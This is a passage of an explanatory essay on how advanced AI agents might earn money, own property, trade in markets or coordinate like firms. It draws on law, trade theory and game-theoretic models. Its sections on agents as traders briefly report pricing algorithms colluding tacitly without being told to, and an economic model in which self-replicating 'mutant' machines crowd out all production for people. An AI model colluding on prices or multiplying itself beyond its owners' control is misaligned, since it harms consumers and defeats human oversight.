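# Markets, Competition and Income Support Among Advanced AI Agents

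## What it would mean for an AI agent to earn, own and receive an income

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act and transact with limited human supervision. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh consider it possible that within a decade such agents will work across the whole economy, planning over long periods with little direct oversight. Large numbers of highly capable agents might then trade and compete in markets for the money and computing power they need, or they might coordinate in some other way. It is also unclear whether a fixed, equal income would make sense for them, as it might for people.

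Both questions depend on what an agent would spend an income on and who would own it. Agents in late 2026 already spend a good deal of money, but under US law, at least, they own none of it.

### What an agent consumes

An agent's most basic need is compute, the processing capacity it runs on. Customers pay for compute by the hour when they rent machines, or by the token (a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than an English word) when they use a model on somebody else's machines. Agents also need data, access to tools and, for many tasks, money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes research agents that would have to compensate other organisations' agents for proprietary data and simulators, and a robot that pays a second robot for the time and energy an errand takes. A third agent, which knows where all the other robots are, charges the second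 robot a fee for advice on whether the offered price is fair.

Compute differs from the rest of the list because an agent can't do anything without it, including decide what to buy. It also costs more the longer an agent runs and the more it thinks. Suppose a model provider charges $2 per million tokens a model reads and $10 per million it writes (both prices are invented). At each step, the agent re-reads everything it has written so far, then writes new text, including its reasoning.

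| Run | Tokens written | Tokens re-read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, 1,000 new tokens each | 100,000 | 4.95 million | $10.90 |
| 100 steps, 2,000 new tokens each | 200,000 | 9.9 million | $21.80 |
| 200 steps, 1,000 new tokens each | 200,000 | 19.9 million | $41.80 |

Somebody has to pay for an agent to think longer. Doubling the thinking at each step doubles the bill, while doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples it, because the agent re-reads a much longer record at the later steps. In practice, bills rise less steeply because providers charge less for text a model has recently read and an agent can replace its old record with a summary.

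Compute is scarce in the economist's sense, meaning that if it were free, users would want more than exists. A price is what a buyer gives up to get one unit of something, and a market is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers trade at prices they both accept. Prices also convey information, an idea that Hadfield and Koh trace to the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. For example, when a large data centre fails, compute becomes more expensive and users everywhere cut back, even those who never hear about the failure.

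### Who pays, and how

The principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, holds the account with the model provider and pays the bill. The principal also opens and funds the card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet that the agent uses for purchases, often with a spending limit. Technology companies have begun to build standards for these payments. Coinbase's x402, from 2025, lets a website require a small digital payment from a piece of software before answering its request. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, a user signs a digital mandate that sets out what the agent may buy.

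Tomašev and colleagues also consider separate currencies for agents as a design option. Such a currency would partly insulate very fast trading among agents and the rest of the economy from each other, so that a crash in one need not immediately spread to the other. Holders might exchange it for ordinary money to fund computation or actions in the physical world. They expect that these exchanges would need human oversight.

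Agents also bring in money. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna runs Andon Market, a small shop that opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business AI can manage. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires the employees. In everyday speech we would say Luna earns money, but legally the takings have to belong to somebody else.

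### Whether an AI can own anything

An entity must be a legal person to own property. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, who are human beings with inalienable rights, from juristic persons, such as companies, which hold some of the same rights for practical reasons. Historians usually trace the second category to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, under which a monastery could hold certain rights as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person, although it had no soul.

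AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains that US law does not recognise AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own. An agent therefore cannot own money. It remains unsettled whether an AI is a product, a service, a platform or some other kind of object.

Several state legislatures want to make that permanent. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, in a law aimed mainly at animals and the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee became the fourth state in April 2026 with Public Chapter 781, which excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), a bill-tracking page. AI Frontiers counts 12 states in which lawmakers have introduced such bills since 2022. These laws change little in the short run,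 since AI systems had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

More states may pass similar laws. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). But LegiList's tracking page, *HB 3546* (2026), shows no action after April 21 and no enactment. A Kentucky representative has requested a similar bill for 2027. However, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law in court on separation-of-powers grounds. The case was pending in June.

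Ohio's bill, the General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, bears most directly on income. It would bar an AI system from owning or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Any assets the system generated or managed would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Three different companies may fill those roles, and the bill has no rule for choosing among them. An agent could presumably still operate an account in its principal's name, because the ban concerns what the law recognises an AI as owning or controlling. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page showed the bill still in committee in the spring of 2026, and Ohio was not among the four states with enacted bans that AI Frontiers listed in September.

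*AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fasken, describes a draft law from Delaware's government that would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which an AI agent would manage without directors, executives or employees. A member, who may be a human or another company, would provide the capital and have limited liability, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or failure to keep the company adequately funded. The company could sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name, but it could not engage in banking. A committee of state officials would decide which companies could enter a trial scheme, in which individual tests would generally last no more than 24 months, and the AI would have to check each planned action against built-in limits and keep a log. Lawmakers had not introduced the draft by mid-November 2026, and the legislature returns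 in January 2027.

Accounts of the draft differ on who would own the assets. WHYY, the Philadelphia public broadcaster, reports in *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the agent could own them. Fasken, in a fuller account, says the company would own them and the member would be in a position close to a shareholder's, which better fits the agent's role as manager. Hoel and Aguirre, who oppose rights for AI, argue that the arrangement would still give the agent corporate rights in practice. Whether they are right depends partly on how easily the member could take money out or replace the manager, because an agent that controls money nobody can recall has most of the benefits of owning it.

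The state bans may not block this route. AI Frontiers points out that the enacted laws leave open whether non-persons may run a corporation. Ohio's bill would close that gap by also barring an AI from serving as a company's officer, director or manager.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has made a more radical proposal, the closest of these to letting an AI keep what it earns. Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved*, a critical opinion piece from mid-2026, describes his plan for a corporation that AI would both own and operate. The corporation could have human shareholders but would not need any.

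### Three things "income for an AI" can mean

People who discuss paying AI agents often have different arrangements in mind. Asking who owns the money left over when the agent stops running helps distinguish them.

A *tool budget* is money or compute that a principal gives an agent to use for the principal's purposes. Hadfield and Koh quote a test from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a person gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The principal owns the stake, any profit and whatever the agent leaves unspent. A company might give all its agents equal budgets, but it would do so because equal budgets got the work done well, not to be fair to the agents.

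A *user allowance* gives each person's agent an equal amount to spend on that person's behalf. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way on some of its user's preferences, the other compensates it in agent currency, and the first later spends that currency on a request that matters more to its user. If everyone's assistant began with the same amount, the currency would be divided equally among people, and anything left over would belong to the user. Equal allowances would not guarantee equal results, since more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users in early studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite.

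An *own income* is money or compute that an AI holds for its own ends, with no principal entitled to the remainder. This meaning is the closest to a human income and requires the most. The AI would need ownership, or control secure enough to serve as ownership, which US law does not give it directly. It would also need ends of its own that last long enough for an income to serve them, and the evidence that AIs have such ends is mixed. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents do, weighing outcomes by value and probability. They also cite work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable, and they stress that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising. Whether an AI with lasting ends should hold property is a separate question, and researchers including Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that it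 could be useful.

"Equal compute for every agent," for example, could describe a company's scheduling rule, a policy of equality among citizens or a form of support for machines, and a good argument for one may not support the others.

### Basic income, and why equal payments suit people

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment of the same amount to every person, with no means test and no requirement to work. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare it with other ways of sharing wealth if AI comes to do most of the work. Under universal basic services, the state provides necessities free of charge. Under universal basic capital, it gives people assets, such as shares, so they can live off the dividends. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state keeps the assets and can pay the dividends to citizens. Trammell and Ho liken the choice among such schemes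 to the choice between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps.

Agents, too, could receive support in kind or as money. A monthly compute quota resembles food stamps, because the agent can use it only to run. Money would let the agent buy data or save instead. A server of its own would be an endowment, which is given once at the start, while an income is paid regularly. A guaranteed minimum, or floor, tops up only those who fall below a set level.

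Equal payments reduce inequality without making holdings equal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one holder in a large population has everything. If two agents hold $10 and $90, their Gini coefficient is 0.4. If each then receives $50 from outside, they hold $60 and $140, and the coefficient falls to 0.2, although the gap between them is still $80.

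Each person has one body, so a government can count its residents, pay each of them once and treat a second claim under another name as fraud. It is therefore clear what an equal payment per person means. The case for paying everybody the same amount depends partly on that clarity, though its supporters seldom need to say so.

People also have roughly similar needs. Food, shelter and warmth cost adults in the same town about the same, so equal payments do them roughly equal good. Welfare systems usually pay more to people with much greater needs, such as those with serious disabilities.

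Slow reproduction keeps the cost predictable. If a government divides a fixed pot *B* equally among *N* people, each receives *B*/*N*. A population that grows by 1 percent a year shrinks the payment by about 1 percent a year, which gives the government time to raise more revenue. If the number of claimants doubled in a week, every payment would halve.

People in a democracy have comparable political standing. Each adult has one vote, and no single recipient is strong enough to seize everyone else's share. Trammell and Ho address the worry that a basic income would become fragile once most people's labour had lost its value. They answer that rich countries already maintain large transfers to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute.

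Any of these four premises may fail for AI agents.

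## The case that AI agents would form markets

An income is useful to an agent only if the agent can buy something with it, so it matters whether AI agents would trade with one another. The argument that they would trade starts from the fact that they would have different goals and knowledge, and would all run short of compute. It does not assume that agents are greedy or resemble people.

### Different goals, private knowledge and scarce compute

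Agents that work for different principals have different goals. A hospital's agent and an insurer's agent may run on the same model and still pursue opposite outcomes when they negotiate over a bill. They also have different information, since the hospital's agent can read patient records that the insurer's agent can't, and each has reasons to withhold some of its information. Agents also differ in skill, because developers train models for particular kinds of work and principals give their agents different tools.

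Compute would stay scarce even among extremely capable agents. Chips will do more as the technology improves, but more capable agents can also do more with an extra hour of compute, so their principals will pay more for it. Tomašev and colleagues expect demand for AI services to grow as agents become better and more efficient, and they cite research indicating that complex tasks may need more computation each time a model works on them. As long as some useful task goes undone for lack of compute, giving an hour to one agent means denying it to another, and the value of the best alternative use is that hour's opportunity cost.

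If all the agents shared one goal and pooled everything they knew, they could calculate which of them should get the hour. Prices can allocate it without a shared goal or shared knowledge. At a price of $5, an agent that would gain $8 from the hour buys it and an agent that would gain $3 does not. Neither has to explain its plans or approve of the other's.

The classic paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) grants that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a single mind had all the relevant information, but argues that no one ever does. Much of the useful knowledge in an economy concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly and is lost when officials combine it into statistics.

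In Hayek's example of a tin shortage, higher prices make users cut back, as they do when a data centre fails. Some users switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never thought about tin. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network in which each producer has to watch only a few dials.

He was writing about people, who can't put everything they know into a report and couldn't read a million reports from others. AI agents can send each other huge records in seconds, so that part of his argument is weaker for them. But agents with rival principals would often refuse to share what they know, or exaggerate their needs if a planner asked. When an agent buys something, it reveals only how much it is willing to pay, and it has to back that claim with money.

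Hayek also thought that a single mind controlling an economy would need to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it mattered, so that it didn't have to reconsider the whole economy at every small change. A planner running a million identical agents would therefore probably keep something like prices in its accounts, even if no money changed hands.

### Why a stronger agent would buy from a weaker one

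An agent can gain from trading with another even if it is better at everything. David Ricardo showed this in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his 1817 book on political economy. In his example, England needs 100 workers for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal still gains by making wine and trading it for English cloth, because it uses 80 workers to get cloth that would have taken 90 to make.

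The same arithmetic applies to compute. Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each have 10 hours of compute a day (the numbers are invented). In an hour, the strong agent can fix 12 software bugs or summarise 12 documents, while the weak agent can fix 2 bugs or summarise 6 documents. Each agent's principal wants some bugs fixed and some documents summarised.

The strong agent could fix one bug in the five minutes it takes to write a summary. The weak agent gives up only a third of a fix for each summary it writes. Both therefore gain if the strong agent trades fixes for the weak agent's summaries at any rate between a third of a fix and one fix per summary. The table uses a rate of half a fix.

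| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 60 fixes, 60 summaries | 75 fixes, 60 summaries |
| Weak agent | 10 fixes, 30 summaries | 15 fixes, 30 summaries |
| Both together | 70 fixes, 90 summaries | 90 fixes, 90 summaries |

Without trade, each agent splits its day evenly between the two jobs. With trade, the weak agent spends the whole day writing 60 summaries and sells 30 of them to the strong agent for 15 bug fixes. The strong agent then has to write only 30 summaries itself and uses the two and a half hours it saves to fix 30 more bugs. The trade works because the weak agent gives up fewer bug fixes for each summary than the strong agent does, which economists call comparative advantage.

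Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to specialise, provided the market can trace who contributed what. If one agent answers a user's question with help from three others, the user sees only the first. The payment has to be split among all four according to how much each contributed, or the three helpers have no reason to become good at their part.

The example assumes that each agent keeps its own 10 hours. It ignores the possibility that those hours could be reassigned, which matters more for AI agents than for countries. Ricardo recognised that if capital and labour could move freely, it would be best for Portugal to make both the wine and the cloth. He thought this did not happen because people disliked leaving home and worried about property they could not watch over. The owner of a data centre has much weaker attachments and can rent the same chips to a different customer within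 minutes.

In the example, the weak agent produces 60 summaries a day with its 10 hours of compute, while the strong agent could produce 120 fixes or summaries with the same hours. If the weak agent's owner rented those hours to the strong agent's owner for 80 items a day, both owners would do better than they did by trading, and the weak agent would stop running. The weak agent also could not outbid the strong agent for compute, because it produces only 6 summaries an hour and the strong agent could offer nearly 12 for that hour.

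*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people's labour will sell for enough to live on. Another forum post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, argues that the theory predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions. One condition is that the stronger party has to trade for what it wants and can't simply take it.

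Owners who can rent compute freely would still trade, but mostly in compute itself. Agents would still sell what a buyer could not get by renting more chips, such as private data, a legal permission or the use of a robot in the right place. The case for markets among AI agents therefore depends more on separate owners and private knowledge than on differences in skill.

### Markets inside computers

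Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed in *Markets and Computation* that programs should own, buy and sell processor time and memory. They called such systems agoric, after the Greek word for a marketplace. The machine's owner would charge programs for using it, and programs would pass the cost on to whoever they served, sometimes adding a royalty.

They were reacting to the way operating systems share out resources. A round-robin scheduler gives each running program a turn on the processor, so a program can increase its share, and shrink the other programs' shares, by starting copies of itself. If programs have to pay for their turns, a copy brings no advantage unless its work is worth what its turns cost.

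The two researchers worked out some of the details in a companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), which treats processor scheduling as an auction and storage as a matter for negotiation. A program that has waited a long time can raise its bid automatically until it wins a turn. Programs pay rent for memory, and the system deletes data that nobody will pay to keep.

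Prices would also guide choices that a central scheduler handles badly. A program can store a result for reuse, or delete it and recompute it later. If other programs request the result ten times an hour and each recomputation costs 2 cents, storing it is worth up to 20 cents an hour. When memory becomes more expensive, programs delete their least valuable stored results first, and no central scheduler has to know which ones those are.

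Miller and Drexler had to show that simple programs could trade sensibly. They pointed to laboratory experiments with double auctions, in which buyers and sellers all announce offers and anyone can accept one. The human participants could communicate only through bids and acceptances, did no sophisticated calculations, and knew nothing about each other's preferences, yet prices quickly settled where economic theory predicts. Spencer Star then ran similar auctions among programs with simple decision rules and got comparable results. If these results are right, agents may not need to be very clever to form a working market, although a double auction for one good is about the easiest market to form.

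However, Miller and Drexler thought some tasks would be too small to trade over, because the transaction costs of finding a partner, agreeing a price and keeping accounts would exceed any benefit. The economist Ronald Coase had used the same reasoning in 1937 to explain why firms exist. Miller and Drexler therefore predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", with small programs grouped into something like companies. The boundary today is roughly where their argument would put it. Operating systems still mostly use central rules to share out processor time, while separate businesses buy compute from one another by the hour.

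### Why the agent economy may be accidental and open

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. They distinguish emergent economies, which grow as people adopt agents for their own reasons, from intentional ones, which somebody designs. They also distinguish permeable economies, where money and shocks pass freely to and from the human economy, from impermeable ones.

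A company might build an intentional, impermeable economy to watch how its agents trade before letting them use real money. An emergent, fully permeable economy, by contrast, is the human economy with AI agents in it. The payment standards that technology companies introduced in 2025 suggest a move toward this second kind, because they let agents pay ordinary businesses on behalf of customers.

Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead to this outcome because no single person or firm controls how permeable the economy is. Each business that connects its agents to real customers makes the boundary slightly more permeable, and a business that refuses loses sales without closing the boundary. Separation is therefore a collective action problem, since many parties would have to hold back together. Total separation would also be pointless because people want agents that can book real hotels.

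An open economy also lets problems spread. According to Hadfield and Koh, automated trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices that erased about $1 trillion within 15 minutes. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents could cause similar crashes in other markets. They also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which people's assistants haggle far faster than anybody could follow. They would prefer a deliberately designed economy, with equal starting budgets for users' agents and several layers of oversight.

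Their forecast is plausible, and it explains well why nobody is likely to wall off the agent economy. But it gives less reason to think that agents would use markets in the first place, because it assumes that many owners deploy agents for their own purposes. If one company ran most of the world's agents, it might direct most of their work centrally instead of having them trade.

### How agents might differ from textbook traders

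Textbook economics assumes that traders know what they want and are good at getting it, but developers can't be sure that either is true of their agents. Hadfield and Koh cite tests of economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33 percent better than guessing on problems such as solving simple games. In separate tests, almost all the models did barely better than chance at working out how a firm should maximise its profit. These results are old for this field, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

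Their worry about prices is likely to last longer. AI shoppers can compare thousands of offers with almost no effort, which should make markets more competitive. But an agent may misjudge what its principal wants. When many small buyers make independent mistakes, the mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. If a popular shopping agent slightly overrates one brand of laptop, demand for that brand rises across the whole market, and so does its price, even though people don't like the laptop any more than before.

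Hadfield and Koh also describe a more extreme possibility, from a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. A few "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than they wear out, and buyers can't perfectly tell them from ordinary ones. The mutants take over in every stable outcome. Machines then produce only more machines, and human consumption falls to zero. Trade continues throughout, so agents could form an active market that produces nothing for people.

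Agents may also trade without really competing. In simulations that Hadfield and Koh review, pricing algorithms that learned independently often settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. One explanation is that they explored too little to discover that undercutting a rival would pay. A study of German petrol stations after they began using pricing algorithms in 2017 also provides real-world evidence of weaker competition.

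All of this gives reason to doubt that markets among agents would work as well as they do in economics textbooks, but it does not show that agents would refuse to trade.

### A model in which agents refuse to buy

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly challenges this case. In the paper's model, an agent may turn down purchases that would clearly benefit it, because it cares about where the money goes afterwards.

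The simplest version has two agents, A and B, and a fixed amount of money. In every round, each agent spends everything it has. A spends a share *p* of its money on B's services, and B spends a share *q* on A's. That money goes to the other agent. Each agent spends the rest on supplying itself and keeps that money. A gets *a* units of value per dollar from supplying itself and *b* units per dollar from buying from B.

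After many rounds, the amount flowing from A to B equals the amount flowing back. If the total is one unit of money, A then holds *q*/(*p* + *q*) of it. A's value per round is its money multiplied by what it gets for each dollar:

V(A) = *q*/(*p* + *q*) × [*pb* + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose each agent values self-supply at 1 per dollar and purchases at 1.5 per dollar. Each starts with half the money. The table shows what each gets per round in the long run.

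| | B buys everything from A | B buys nothing from A |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys everything from B** | A 0.75, B 0.75 | A 0, B 1 |
| **A buys nothing from B** | A 1, B 0 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |

If both agents buy, each holds half the money and gets 1.5 per dollar, for a total of 0.75. If neither buys, each gets 0.5, so both are better off with full trade. But if B keeps buying, A can do still better by stopping, because A then ends up with all the money and gets 1. A also gains from smaller cuts. If B spends all its money on A, A gets 0.83 by spending half its money on B and 0.95 by spending a tenth. B can reason in the same way, so the agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which both stop buying and end up with 0.5.

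The table also shows why purchases have to be worth at least twice as much as self-supply. An agent that trades fully holds half the money, and an agent that stops while the other goes on buying ends up with all of it. Half the money is as good as all of it only if each dollar brings twice the value. Cai and colleagues prove that if purchases fall short of doubling the value for either agent, the only equilibrium is no trade. (An equilibrium is a combination of choices that no agent can improve on by changing its own choice alone.)

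Even a larger gain does not guarantee trade. If purchases are worth 3 per dollar and self-supply is worth 1, there are three equilibria. In the first, both agents buy everything and get 1.5 each. In the second, both spend half their money on each other and get 1 each. In the third, neither buys and each gets 0.5, which persists because neither wants to be the only buyer.

The paper's title comes from a version with four agents, two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. Each AI gives any buyer more value per dollar than either human does, so the AIs have no reason to buy from the humans. The humans don't buy from the AIs either, because their money would never come back to them. In every equilibrium, the two groups don't trade with each other, and the humans get no benefit from the superintelligence next door.

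Cai and colleagues also give an example with three agents, in which the first can get 9.8 units of value per dollar from the second or 1 unit per dollar from the third. The first agent does best to spend everything on the third, because the third spends half its money on the first, while the second spends only 1 percent. Solving the model with their numbers gives the first agent about 27 percent of all the money if it buys from the third, and under 3 percent if it buys from the second. The two choices are very close in long-run value, though, at 0.274 for buying from the third and 0.271 for buying from the second.

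### What the refusal to trade depends on

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on what happens to money that an agent spends on itself. In the model, the agent keeps that money and also gets something for it, so an agent with twice the money can supply itself with twice as much. AI agents mostly can't do this. An agent that does a job itself usually rents compute, so the money goes to the provider and leaves the agent's account, as it would if the agent hired somebody else. If its principal owns the hardware, the money stays in the account, but a larger balance doesn't increase what the chips can do. Cai and colleagues suggest thinking of self-supply as a purchase from a hidden partner that spends all its income back with the agent, but few cloud providers do that.

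The agents also choose their spending shares once and never change them, which is why A can drain B of money while B keeps buying. A real agent would presumably notice that the other had stopped buying, and would stop too. Suppose the two agents agree to spend the same share, *x*, on each other. Each then holds half the money and, in the example, gets 0.5 + 0.25*x*, which rises from 0.5 with no trade to 0.75 with full trade. The doubling condition no longer applies, and any purchase that beats self-supply is worth making.

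A contract could hold both sides to such an agreement, as could a direct swap of services. AI agents may also have an option that people lack, which is to read each other's source code and base their decisions on it. Hadfield and Koh discuss such agents and cite a 2004 result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz that programs of this kind can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Two agents could each follow a rule to buy only if the other's code contains the same rule, so that neither could stop buying while the other kept paying. Each would have to be sure that the code it read was the code the other was running.

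Standard trade theory differs from the model most in how it treats prices. In the model, a dollar spent on B always brings A the same value, however poor B becomes. Ricardo argues that prices would adjust. In his example, England learns to make wine more cheaply and stops importing it, but still sells cloth to Portugal. Money flows into England, so prices rise there and fall in Portugal. Cloth that cost £45 in England and £50 in Portugal might rise to £46 or £47 in England and fall to £48 or £49 in Portugal, until exporting it no longer pays. Money ends up distributed so that countries trade as they would if they were bartering.

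By the same logic, if an agent sold to others but never bought, everyone else's services would get cheaper until it was better off buying some. The four-agent result would not hold if prices adjusted this way. Cai and colleagues assume that the AIs always offer more value per dollar than the humans, but the humans could cut their prices until some of their services were the better bargain. Comparative advantage works through this adjustment, although the price that attracts a buyer may be too low for the seller to live on.

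Cai and colleagues leave other complications to future work, including different kinds of products, a growing money supply, and agents that care about the near future as well as the distant one. An impatient agent would be more willing to buy because it gets the service immediately and loses the money only gradually.

Their model does show why an agent with a limited budget should care whether its suppliers ever buy anything from it. This would matter most in a sealed economy with a fixed stock of its own currency. In the open economy that Tomašev and colleagues expect, principals and customers would keep bringing in new money, and an agent that hired good help could earn back what it spent from people other than its suppliers.

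## The case that AI agents would coordinate without markets

People who work for the same company rarely charge each other for help. An accountant who needs last month's sales figures asks a colleague for them, and a manager decides which of two projects gets the new server. Companies buy and sell in markets, but they coordinate most of their internal work through instructions. AI agents could organise much of their work in the same way, and some features of AI make coordinating by instruction easier for them than for people.

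### Why firms exist

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has transaction costs. A buyer has to learn the prices, negotiate, write a contract and check that the seller keeps to it. An employer avoids most of this by signing one general contract with a worker, who then follows instructions within agreed limits. But managing people is costly too, and it gets harder as a firm grows, because managers lose track of what everyone is doing. A firm therefore takes on work until managing the next job itself would cost as much as buying it on the market.

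Suppose a company needs 500 small jobs a day (all the numbers are invented). Each job it buys from outsiders costs $3 in searching, negotiating and checking. The first job it manages itself costs 10 cents to coordinate, the second 20 cents, and so on. The thirtieth costs $3, so the company does 30 jobs itself and buys the other 470. The table shows what happens if AI makes contracts, management or both ten times cheaper.

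| | Transaction cost per job | Cost of managing the *n*th job | Jobs inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3.00 | 10*n* cents | 30 |
| Cheaper contracts | $0.30 | 10*n* cents | 3 |
| Cheaper management | $3.00 | *n* cents | 300 |
| Both cheaper | $0.30 | *n* cents | 30 |

If both costs fall equally, the company stays the same size. Whether agents will trade or take orders therefore depends on which cost falls further, not just on AI making coordination cheap.

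### Copies with the same goals

The best-known argument that AI would make management cheaper comes from the computer engineer Wei Dai, in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of mental work people do. Large firms can often produce things more cheaply than small ones, but the cost of coordinating human employees rises faster than their number and eventually stops a firm from growing. If copies of one AGI with the same goals replaced the employees, much of that cost would disappear and the firm could keep expanding. Dai thought the same could be true of countries, and that one running its whole economy through a single AGI might outcompete any that refused to.

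Much of the cost of managing people comes from their separate interests. Employees want promotions, hide mistakes and sometimes do as little as they can get away with, so firms pay for bonuses, audits and supervisors. Copies of an AI agent that all want the same result would need none of these.

Agents with identical goals still need to tell each other what they have learned. The forum post *AGIs as collectives* predicts that developers would copy a trained AGI many times and let the copies communicate, because sharing new knowledge would make them more efficient. But sharing everything with everyone would be expensive. Suppose 1,000 copies each write a report of 1,000 tokens. At the invented prices from the start of this report, $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million read, the reports would cost $10 to write and almost $2,000 for every copy to read all the others. If one coordinator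 read them all and sent everyone a summary of 1,000 tokens, the reading would cost about $4. Even agents with identical goals would therefore have reason to set up something like a management hierarchy.

Dai's argument also assumes that the copies have the same goal, which identical software doesn't guarantee. Two copies instructed to "make as much money as you can for your owner" have rival goals if their owners differ. The argument is strongest for agents that work for one owner, or for AIs that all acquired the same lasting goal in training.

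### Merging goals

Agents that start with different goals might also combine them. In a mailing list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs with cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that occur when managers and staff serve themselves instead of the owners. Two AIs could merge by creating a third AI to pursue the goals of both, and Dai suggested that this might suit them much better than mergers suit companies.

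A later post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, describes this as combining utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a score for how much an agent wants it. The simplest way to combine two of them is a weighted average:

U = *w* × U(A) + (1 − *w*) × U(B)

Suppose agent A wants to test new materials and agent B wants to translate old books. Each has 11 hours of compute a day but spends one negotiating with the other and checking their contracts, which leaves 10 for its goal. A merged AI would have all 22 hours for the two goals. If each goal's score is the logarithm of the hours it gets, so that extra hours help less and less, the merged AI does best by spending 22*w* hours on materials and the rest on books, where *w* is the share of weight it gives to materials. At *w* = 0.5, each goal gets 11 hours instead of 10.

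Both agents gain from merging at any weight between about 0.45 and 0.55, but A would prefer the top of that range and B the bottom. A weight of 0.55 would give A's goal about 12 hours and B's about 10. Like a budget in a market, the weight determines how much of the shared compute each goal receives. Merging would remove prices between the two agents, but they would still have to agree on how to divide the compute.

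Nobody can merge agents' goals in a new AI with today's models. Developers can't extract a complete utility function from a model, and before handing over its compute, each agent would need to be convinced that the new AI had the agreed goals. If a company can retrain its agent or switch it off, the agent also can't guarantee to another company's agent that its goals will stay merged.

### How cheap bargaining could shrink firms

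Other economists expect AI to reduce the cost of contracts. In *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the economics of AI, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that AI agents may soon do the activities behind Coase's transaction costs very cheaply. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and monitor a contract for months at little extra cost. The economists expect large changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy. If nothing else changed, cheaper contracts would lead firms to buy more from suppliers and employ fewer people.

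However, Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents could cause congestion. If asking for a quote takes no effort, every supplier may receive thousands of requests from buyers who aren't serious. Sellers could also make their prices harder to compare. Their chapter covers agents that work for people and firms, and deliberately excludes superintelligent AI.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, takes the idea further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity. In it, personal agents negotiate over problems that governments now handle with rules, such as traffic, noise and pollution. On a street where a child has asthma, for example, the family's agent asks a high price for letting a diesel truck through, and the truck's agent either pays the family and their neighbours or takes another route. People don't make such deals today because the bargaining would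 take far longer than the detour.

Some deals fail even if talking is free. Suppose a developer needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. Each can hold out for most of the profit, and if several do, the project collapses. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. Krier argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, but this depends on how the software sets the payment. If it uses the highest figure entered, the owner who enters that figure can raise everyone's payment, including their own, by asking for more. Krier also proposes a tax on the value that people claim, which makes exaggeration expensive.

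A bargaining club is an organisation that represents its members, so easier bargaining may create some organisations while it shrinks others. Krier also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, and faster negotiation doesn't fix that.

### Could an AI plan a whole economy?

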